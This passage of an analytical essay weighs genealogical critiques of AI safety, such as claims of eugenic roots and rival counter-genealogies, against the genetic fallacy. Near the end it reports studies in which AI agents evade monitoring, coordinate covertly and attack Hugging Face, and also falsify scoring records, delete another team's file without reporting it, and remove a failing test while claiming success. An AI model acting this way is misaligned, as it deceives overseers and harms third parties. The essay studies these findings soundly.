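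Family planning had more mixed origins. Marie Stopes, who opened birth control clinics in Britain, named her organisation the Society for Constructive Birth Control and Racial Progress and offered a contraceptive cap called "Prorace". But Leonard Darwin, an early president of the Eugenics Society, worried that only prudent people would use contraception, leaving the imprudent to have most of the children. The Eugenics Society allied with the National Birth Control Association only in the 1930s. Some campaigners were convinced eugenicists, while others only wanted women to have access to contraception. Historians still disagree about whether the American campaigner Margaret Sanger believed the eugenic arguments or used them to win allies.

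The later history of family planning gives the critics of AI safety some support. From the 1950s, a movement to control population growth promoted contraception in poorer countries, usually without any argument about genes. It contributed to forced sterilisations, including in India under Indira Gandhi. Sear argues that this movement shared the eugenicists' assumption that some groups are superior to others. People can therefore drop the word "eugenics" and still treat others in much the same way.

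But these cases also undermine Gebru and Torres's claim that present-day prejudice exists "as a result" of eugenic roots. Demographers inherited a committee from eugenicists and mostly rejected what its founders believed. Sear had to look at what later demographers did to find this out. These cases also show that strong evidence of eugenic ancestry would be a eugenics society founding an institution or lobbying for one. No eugenics society is known to have done either for an AI safety institute, and the closest textual link is Bostrom's passage on fertility. If eugenic ancestry were enough to discredit a field, the case against demography would be much stronger than the case against AI safety.

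### A genealogy of the critics

Someone has also done to Gebru and Torres roughly what they did to AI safety. In *The Great Idolatry*, an essay on Substack, the author argues that their hostility to TESCREAL belongs to a bundle of its own, called R9PRESENTATIONALism. The name stands for 23 qualities, which start with "relational" and nine words beginning with P, and end with "localist". The story has five main steps:

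1. During and after the Reformation, Jesuits and some royalist Anglicans attacked Calvinists, and also Jansenists, who were Catholics with similar beliefs about predestination. The attackers defended free will, ritual and the authority of church and king.
2. After the French Revolution, conservatives such as Edmund Burke turned the same complaints against the Enlightenment, so an objection to predestination became an objection to determinism.
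3. In the nineteenth century this outlook won little popular support, but artists and writers kept it alive and added a dislike of capitalism.
4. After the Second World War, it appealed to people who were tired of capitalism, communism and fascism alike.
5. From the 1960s, professional activists brought it into the left, where Gebru and Torres picked it up.

When the author posted a summary on a discussion forum, one reader asked whether it was satire and another thought it worked better as satire than as history, though the author meant it seriously. A third reader found the story fascinating and asked how to check whether it was true. The author admitted that the summary needed sources and promised to cite them more fully in later instalments.

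We can already check one step, the link between Richard Price and Edmund Burke. The author mentioned Price, the dissenting minister who published Bayes's theorem after Thomas Bayes died, in a reply to a reader. Price preached in favour of the French Revolution, and Burke answered him by name in *Reflections on the Revolution in France*. This link is as good as Catherine's debt to Montesquieu, but it covers about one year out of four centuries.

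The author offers no comparable evidence for the modern end of the genealogy. The essay describes most of the critics' arguments as "essentially repackaged versions" of Martin Heidegger's, which implies that someone took them from Heidegger, but the only evidence is that they are similar. Gebru's own research is a much nearer source for her views. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini found that commercial programs misjudged the sex of up to 35% of darker-skinned women and less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Those findings are enough to explain her suspicion of technology companies without a Jesuit's influence.

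One reader defended a milder version, in which the critics have absorbed debatable ideas from this tradition and now take them for common sense. That may be true, but then the ideas were so widespread that almost anyone could have picked them up. The author even finds the outlook in belief systems that officially oppose it, and rules that loose would put almost anyone with an arts degree in the bundle.

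The choice of ancestors is also suspicious. Gebru and Torres are on the left, and the author, who is also on the left, gives them royalists, aristocrats and Heidegger, who joined the Nazi party, as ancestors. The author explicitly sets Luddism aside, although the weavers who smashed machines because of how the owners used them seem to be obvious candidates, and most left-wing readers would think better of them than of the ancestors chosen.

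The essay does contain one fair complaint about selection. According to the essay, Gebru and Torres mention the philosopher Peter Singer only once, to accuse him of advocating infanticide. But the founders of effective altruism openly built on Singer's 1972 argument that people in rich countries should give much more to famine relief. Any rule that would make Yudkowsky an ancestor of AI safety would also make Singer an ancestor of effective altruism.

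### Cults, Communists and degrowth

People who want AI development to go faster have also written hostile histories of AI safety. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that concern about AI risk had become an apocalypse cult of the kind that Western millenarianism has long produced. To show this, he copied Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism and inserted his own comments in square brackets. He equated the "coming fundamental transformation of society" with the arrival of AI, and the purified world that follows with one that has AI bans. The definition also requires a reward for the believers, but he could suggest only that people would admit they had been right.

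Andreessen would fit the definition at least as well. He also expects AI to transform society, after which the price of nearly everything will fall towards zero. He says he is here to bring "the good news", and he ends a later manifesto with a list of "patron saints" that includes Ray Kurzweil. In a February 2026 essay for the Social Science Research Council, Ruby Thelot found an apocalyptic structure in the hopeful stories that Kurzweil and Moravec tell, in which upheaval comes before a new Eden. This kind of likeness can't single out AI safety, and it doesn't show that anyone in the field got the idea from a millenarian.

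Andreessen also linked to a former MIRI researcher's account of her bad experiences there. Her account is better evidence of how some groups in this community have treated people, but it has no bearing on the community's intellectual ancestry.

Andreessen repeated the accusation in April 2026, after an attack on Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with throwing a firebomb at the gate. According to Religion News Service, Andreessen posted the same day that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" were morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence, and added a photograph of Charles Manson. In a January interview, the suspect had called himself an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky's influence. Because he said this before the attack, it is good evidence that Yudkowsky influenced his beliefs about AI. It doesn't show that Yudkowsky encouraged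 violence or leads a cult. Yudkowsky and most other advocates of AI safety condemned the attack, and the man's parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness.

The other accelerationist lineage is political. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) described a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology under various names, including "existential risk", "de-growth" and "the limits of growth". He wrote that many of the ideas behind the campaign came from Communism.

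No prominent accelerationist seems to have come closer than this to tracing AI safety to degrowth, the movement that wants rich countries to produce and consume less. Andreessen treats the two as names for one campaign and doesn't explain how either led to the other. He doesn't mention Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply, and no leading accelerationist seems to have published a history from Malthus to AI safety. Accelerationists call both AI safety advocates and degrowth supporters "decels", short for decelerationists, but that shared name is their own.

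The evidence that AI safety descends from degrowth is poor. The term "existential risk" dates only from 2002, so nobody was campaigning under that name six decades before the manifesto. Bostrom was not arguing for degrowth, since he counted a permanent halt to development as a catastrophe. When the technology newsletter Not Boring brought up degrowth in an article about the dispute, a reader objected that neither the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause nor any leading effective altruist had mentioned it. Pueyo, a supporter of degrowth, did connect it with superintelligence, but under Bostrom's influence.

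A historian could make a slightly better case for Malthus. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used Malthus's reasoning to argue that if people could copy digital workers cheaply, the copies might multiply until their wages only just paid for the computers they ran on. That is a real influence, but it concerns one scenario in the book, and Malthus influenced Darwin much more.

Andreessen's manifesto also contains much stronger evidence for a hostile genealogy of Andreessen himself. He names the Italian Futurist Filippo Tommaso Marinetti as one of his patron saints and paraphrases a passage on the beauty of struggle from Marinetti's 1909 manifesto. Marinetti went on to co-write the Fascist manifesto of 1919. A critic could prove that an early Fascist influenced Andreessen's prose, which is more than anyone has proved about Huxley and Max More. But this would show influence only on the borrowed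 passage and perhaps on a taste for violent metaphors. Andreessen lists authoritarianism among his enemies in the same manifesto.

### Is the set arbitrary?

In *Against TESCREALISM*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog thinks that the TESCREAL label itself is the problem. The post describes someone who wants to discredit democracy but has no good argument against it. This person invents the term "Demotism" for any ideology of rule by the people, includes fascism and communism in it, and then argues that Demotism has killed millions, so we shouldn't risk democracy. An argument of this form could discredit anything, because anyone can invent a category that contains both their target and something terrible.

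Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of a *Washington Spectator* article in which Dave Troy wrote that the TESCREAL ideologies were aligned with Vladimir Putin's agenda. Troy linked cosmism, which began in Russia, to Russian nationalism. A charity that buys malaria nets can then look like an ally of the Kremlin because effective altruism and cosmism are both part of the TESCREAL acronym.

The objection works against people who use the label in this way, but it doesn't show that the seven movements are unrelated. Bentham's Bulldog admits to not knowing what about half of them are, which weakens the argument that they don't belong together. The blogger also calls the claim of eugenic roots completely wrong, arguing that effective altruism goes back to MacAskill, Ord and Singer, none of whom is a eugenicist. But this account leaves out Ord's work with Bostrom on human enhancement.

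The critics' best reply is that they can point to named people, continuous organisations and similar aims. Torres made this kind of case to Religion News Service. Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Altman has put tens of millions of dollars into longevity research and has suggested that we will be the first species "to design our own descendants". The inventor of Demotism would struggle to find a similar network joining fascists to democrats.

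The same three kinds of evidence can be applied to the other lineages:

| Proposed descent | Named people who passed something on | Continuous organisations | Similar aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eugenics to statistics | Yes | Yes | Mostly dropped |
| Eugenics to British demography | Yes | Yes | Mostly dropped |
| Eugenics to family planning | Yes | Some | For some campaigners |
| Extropians to AI safety institutes | Yes | Yes, from 2000 | For some founders |
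| Eugenics to the Extropians | None shown | None shown | In part, on a broad definition |
| Anti-Calvinists to Gebru and Torres | None shown | None shown | Loosely |
| Millenarians to AI safety | None shown | None shown | Loosely |
| Degrowth to AI safety | None shown | None shown | Slowing AI, but not growth in general |

The reply succeeds for the period since the 1990s. The link between the Extropians and the first AI safety institutes is much more like the history of demography than like Demotism or Representationalism. But the critics' title and much of the moral force of their argument depend on the earlier link, from eugenics to the Extropians. The evidence for that link looks more like the evidence for the anti-Calvinist story. In both cases, broadly similar outlooks appear before and after a long gap, though the gap is much shorter for eugenics, and the word "dysgenic" did somehow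 reach Bostrom.

Similar aims are a poor guide to intellectual descent. Demography came out of the eugenics movement, but most demographers no longer share its aims. Gebru and Torres share some attitudes with Burke, but nobody has shown that they got them from him. The critics need separate evidence of shared aims to support their claim that eugenic attitudes persist, and they should not also use those aims to make up for missing evidence of descent.

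A researcher could look for better evidence in that gap by using the Eugenics Society's papers, which survive in the Wellcome Collection in London. They could check the society's members, grants and correspondence from 1957 to the late 1980s against the people whom the early Extropians had read or met. If Ettinger or FM-2030 appeared in those records, the critics would have the kind of evidence that Sear has for demography.

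## What the origin of an idea shows about its merit

Suppose someone found a 1963 letter in the Eugenics Society's archive in which Robert Ettinger thanked Julian Huxley for persuading him that humans should redesign themselves. The critics would then have a documented line from eugenics through Ettinger to the Extropians, and from them to the first AI safety institutes. An engineer who believed that advanced AI might escape human control would still have to decide whether to keep believing it.

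### The genetic fallacy

Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for judging a claim true or false only by where it came from. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, gives an example from about 2,500 years ago. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes remarked that if horses could draw, they would draw gods that looked like horses, suggesting that the Greeks believed in human-looking gods out of vanity. He may have been right about their motive, but their belief could still be true.

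Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined the term in 1934, when the error was doing serious damage. The Nazis were condemning theories, Einstein's among them, for their "Jewish origins". Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who had lost his post in Berlin and fled to Istanbul, insisted that how somebody arrived at a theory and whether the evidence supports it are separate questions. (That is an honourable origin for a distinction, though it doesn't make the distinction sound.)

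People still reason this way about AI. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) complains that politicians treat as settled the conclusion that AI will transform work and world politics, when it is rooted in a "cult" whose members hope to upload their minds. Objecting to "settled" is fair, but the oddity of that hope has no bearing on how many translators will have jobs in 2030, which we can estimate using employment figures.

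### When an origin does count against a belief

There is a better argument nearby. If someone picked her view of AI by tossing a coin, and we pointed this out, she ought to stop relying on it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form:

1. A person holds a belief because of some process.
2. That process does not track the truth, so it could just as easily have produced the belief if it were false.
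3. So the person is not justified in holding the belief.

The conclusion is about the person's justification. A coin toss is no more evidence against a belief than for it, so it gives the woman with the coin no reason to believe the opposite either. If she has other evidence for the belief, she can keep it and disregard the coin.

In the terms of the earlier worked example, a debunking argument tries to show that somebody's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in a community have a 0.8 probability of coming to fear AI whether or not it is dangerous. Their fear is then no evidence either way. A listener who thought the danger 10% likely before she met them should go back to 10%, but she has no reason to go to zero.

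Part of the case against the Extropians is sound. People who hoped to live for ever would have wanted a singularity within their lifetimes, and that hope could have led them to predict one whether or not it was coming. So their enthusiasm in 2000 was very poor evidence that superintelligence was near.

Their fear is harder to explain away, because the same hope gave them a motive to reject it, as it did Yudkowsky. A critic could answer that people who want to be saviours need a catastrophe to avert, and that may well be true of some people in the field.

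Even then, the critic has to show that the unflattering process explains the whole belief. Kahane mentions a theory that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease. The disease might have led Marx to the subject, and he might then have found good reasons for his ideas and believed them for those reasons. Similarly, a student could join an AI safety reading group because her friends were in it and stay convinced because of what she read. Hinton and Bengio knew the argument for years and changed course only after AI systems improved, roughly as one would expect if they were responding to evidence.

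Debunking arguments can also apply to both sides of a dispute. An investor with a billion dollars in an AI company has a strong motive to believe that AI is safe, whether or not it is.

Srinivasan is more pessimistic about the whole method, because the two sides will disagree about how a belief was formed. If someone told her that she is a feminist only because of left-wing indoctrination, she would reply that she reflected on women's experiences, including her own. To decide which description is right, we would already need a view on whether feminism is true. A critic can likewise say that a safety researcher believes whatever LessWrong tells her, and she can say that she followed an argument about machines and goals. Somebody then has to examine the argument, and after that they no longer need its history. I think this objection is right about disputes where the parties share very little,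 but the origins of the beliefs in the coin and investor examples still count against them.

### Origins that strengthen a belief

Some genealogies are meant to raise our confidence in an idea. *Genealogy, Evaluation, and Engineering* (Queloz 2022) discusses one by the philosopher Bernard Williams, who asked why people value truth for its own sake. Williams started from the need to pool information, which people have because nobody can find out alone everything they need to know about their surroundings. But each person will sometimes gain by lying or not bothering to check. If people told the truth only when it benefited them, the pool would be unreliable, so a community does better when its members think truth is worth telling anyway. Learning this needn't make anyone value truth less, and it may show them why the habit of valuing it is worth keeping.

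Whether such a story vindicates anything depends on who hears it. Williams's account will disappoint someone who thinks that truth must have a divine source and reassure someone who only wants reliable information. Queloz quotes the political theorist Judith Shklar, who wrote that "it is because origins can glorify that they can also defame". The effect of the critics' lineage also depends on the audience. Torres means to alarm people by telling them that AI safety came out of transhumanism, but the Mormon Transhumanist Association is proud of Huxley and might be delighted.

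One could write a vindicating genealogy of AI safety along Williams's lines. People who use powerful machines need to be able to correct them, and fast machines leave little time to do so, so somebody has to work on control in advance. Almost anyone can accept that need, including people who find posthumans repellent. The story would give them a reason to want the field to exist, but it wouldn't show how likely a disaster is.

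### Evidence that needs no ancestors

Judging the merit of ideas about AI safety requires looking at the AI systems themselves, and there was plenty to examine in 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the most striking case. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI after a hacking test went wrong in July.

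OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of AI agents, each of which had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents with those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in a system for installing software. About 1,200 agents used this message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models.

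They seem to have wanted to know how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to generate the codes, but expected the scorer to read their records and reject any code they hadn't obtained properly. (The scorer apparently would not have checked.) So they also looked for ways to falsify the records, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of those it evaluated.

A second result comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash came last with 62.8%. Faisal also describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store. The agent deleted a large file that another team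 was still using and did not report this.

Tests can be artificial, but *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for real work. An agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of the sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent removed a failing test and then said it had converted the tests successfully.

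These results show that current agents sometimes pursue a goal by means they have been told not to use, that they sometimes hide this, and that large numbers of them can do so together. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, objects to the word "rogue" as unhelpful anthropomorphism, but the 70,000 messages and files are evidence of the behavior whatever we call it.

The results do not establish that AI will cause human extinction. The agents in July were trying to get a passing score, and their activity declined after many of their runs ended. To cause extinction, a future system would need an aim that humans obstructed and the ability to defeat everyone who tried to stop it. On the second point, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* summarises an earlier METR assessment of four leading companies. That assessment found that agents could plausibly start small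 unauthorised operations but couldn't make them robust against attempts to shut them down. Models have improved considerably since March, so the finding is less reassuring now.

Gray Swan's figures can support either side. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that cheating on small things is a warning about settings where more is at stake. The tracker doesn't test that inference, though the attack on Hugging Face makes it more believable. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% suggests that cheating is not inevitable and that developers can do a lot about it. I think this is good evidence that the control problem is real, but much weaker evidence about how it ends.

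Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, used to work at Open Philanthropy. A critic could cite that job against the findings, but it would discredit them only if she might have reported a huge message board that didn't exist. OpenAI, which had good reason to wish there had been no attack, supplied the records and published its own account. METR's description of its methods gives better grounds for caution. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and it gave METR free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable".

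### Values and priorities

Gray Swan sorts the risks it measures into two groups, listing loss of control under "catastrophic risks" and bias under "general risks". Measuring how often agents cheat could not show whether the two should be swapped.

Brennan argues that the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts. People who expect AI to drive us extinct within 30 years will worry about AI, and people who don't will worry more about climate change. That explains much, but not all, of the quarrel. Two people could agree that the risk of extinction this century is 5% and still disagree about whether preventing it should come before stopping an injustice that is certainly happening now. They could also disagree about whether a future without posthumans would be a loss.

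Origins matter more for claims about values because, as Kahane points out, arguments for them eventually run out of reasons and rest on intuition. If a longtermist finds it obvious that a trillion digital minds would be worth having, and nearly everyone who agrees spent their twenties on the same few forums, she has some reason to wonder whether she would find it obvious if she had not read them. She may decide that she was lucky to find those forums. Srinivasan sees nothing wrong in principle with believing oneself lucky in this way, but warns that people have often used such beliefs to justify dominating others.

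A history can also reveal an assumption. Someone may use "existential risk" for years to mean only the risk of human extinction, and learn only from the term's history that Bostrom's definition is broader. She can then keep the part of it she agrees with.

Srinivasan thinks that many genealogists, including Nietzsche and Foucault, care less about whether an idea is true than about what it does and whose power it serves. One of her examples is the historian Samuel Moyn, who argued that the language of human rights helped powerful countries justify intervention and drew attention away from inequality by focusing only on whether people had enough. The philosopher John Tasioulas replied that one can't blame human rights for what people fail to do about them. Srinivasan defends Moyn, who was explaining why this language became so successful.

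That is a useful model for critics of AI safety, but they would need evidence about recent decades to explain why companies and governments took up the idea of catastrophic risk. Galton's history explains little of that. One possible explanation is commercial. When AI companies first wrote their safety policies, a promise to stop if a model could help build a biological weapon had little effect on their business, whereas a promise about unequal treatment of job applicants would have affected products already on sale. I don't know whether anyone reasoned like this, but internal documents could show it.

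### The case of anti-Blackness

In November 2026 Silva and Serena Oduro, of the research institute Data & Society, made the fullest argument of this kind about race. They start from the theorist Sylvia Wynter's claim that the modern West treats the white, bourgeois man as if he were humanity in general. They argue that the scope of AI safety works the same way, because it determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as bias.

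Part of these critics' argument is that the field neglects racism because it descends from eugenics. They add that the safety movement's idea of intelligence grew out of ranking human worth. If the link to eugenics fails, so does their explanation for the neglect of racism.

Wynter's history would still hold, since it goes back to colonialism and slavery and doesn't depend on Huxley. But it is too broad to explain what is peculiar to AI safety. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that other scholars have also used Wynter to criticise AI ethics, yet ethics papers mention harm to people far more often than safety papers do. Something other than the Western idea of the human must account for that difference.

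Their own data also sit awkwardly with the lineage. Only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Inherited contempt for Black people wouldn't explain why the field's conference papers neglect the catastrophes it talks about most. A duller explanation covers both gaps. About 94% of the papers relied on automated measurements, and researchers may simply choose problems that they can score by computer. (The study left out workshops, preprints and company reports, where more of the work on catastrophes may appear.)

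The other part of the argument concerns the frameworks in which leading developers now set out which dangers will oblige them to act. According to Silva and Oduro, most of these frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most contain no trigger for racial harm, such as a model that systematically disadvantages Black housing applicants. The two exceptions are NVIDIA's framework, which covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires a review by an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

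This part of the argument doesn't depend on where the ideas came from, because a reader can check it in the frameworks. The exceptions also show that a company can cover discrimination in its framework if it wants to. A defender might answer that the frameworks are for emergencies and that other policies and laws deal with discrimination, much as a fire code doesn't cover food hygiene. Silva and Oduro reply that the frameworks determine which tests people build, and so which research gets money. They may be right, but their figures don't show safety crowding out ethics at conferences. Ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted papers while safety grew, and race-focused ethics papers rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025.

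Their strongest evidence is that some safety measures cause harm. Several of the papers they collected found that filters for toxic language, and in one case alignment training, worked badly for racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. The researchers nevertheless presented this as an ethics problem. In the 1990s, airbags killed some children and small adults, and regulators treated that as a defect in a safety device. AI developers could apply the same standard to their filters whether or not Max More had read Huxley.

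### Distinguished ancestors

Distinguished early proponents don't prove a claim, just as disreputable ones don't refute it. PauseAI's page of quotations encourages readers to think that such clever people must have had a point. But Good was equally distinguished before and after he reversed his view of the ultraintelligent machine, so his standing doesn't establish which view was right. And Turing, in his famous 1950 paper on whether machines can think, wrote that the statistical evidence for telepathy was "overwhelming".

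An expert's opinion is still worth something when the expert had evidence that the rest of us lack. The physicists who warned about nuclear weapons in 1945 had built them. Wiener could at least point to Samuel's draughts program, which gives his warning some weight on the narrow question of whether a machine can outplay the person who made it. Neither Good nor Turing had an ultraintelligent machine to study, so anyone who wants to know how AI agents behave when they can't complete a task will learn more from METR's transcripts than from either of them.
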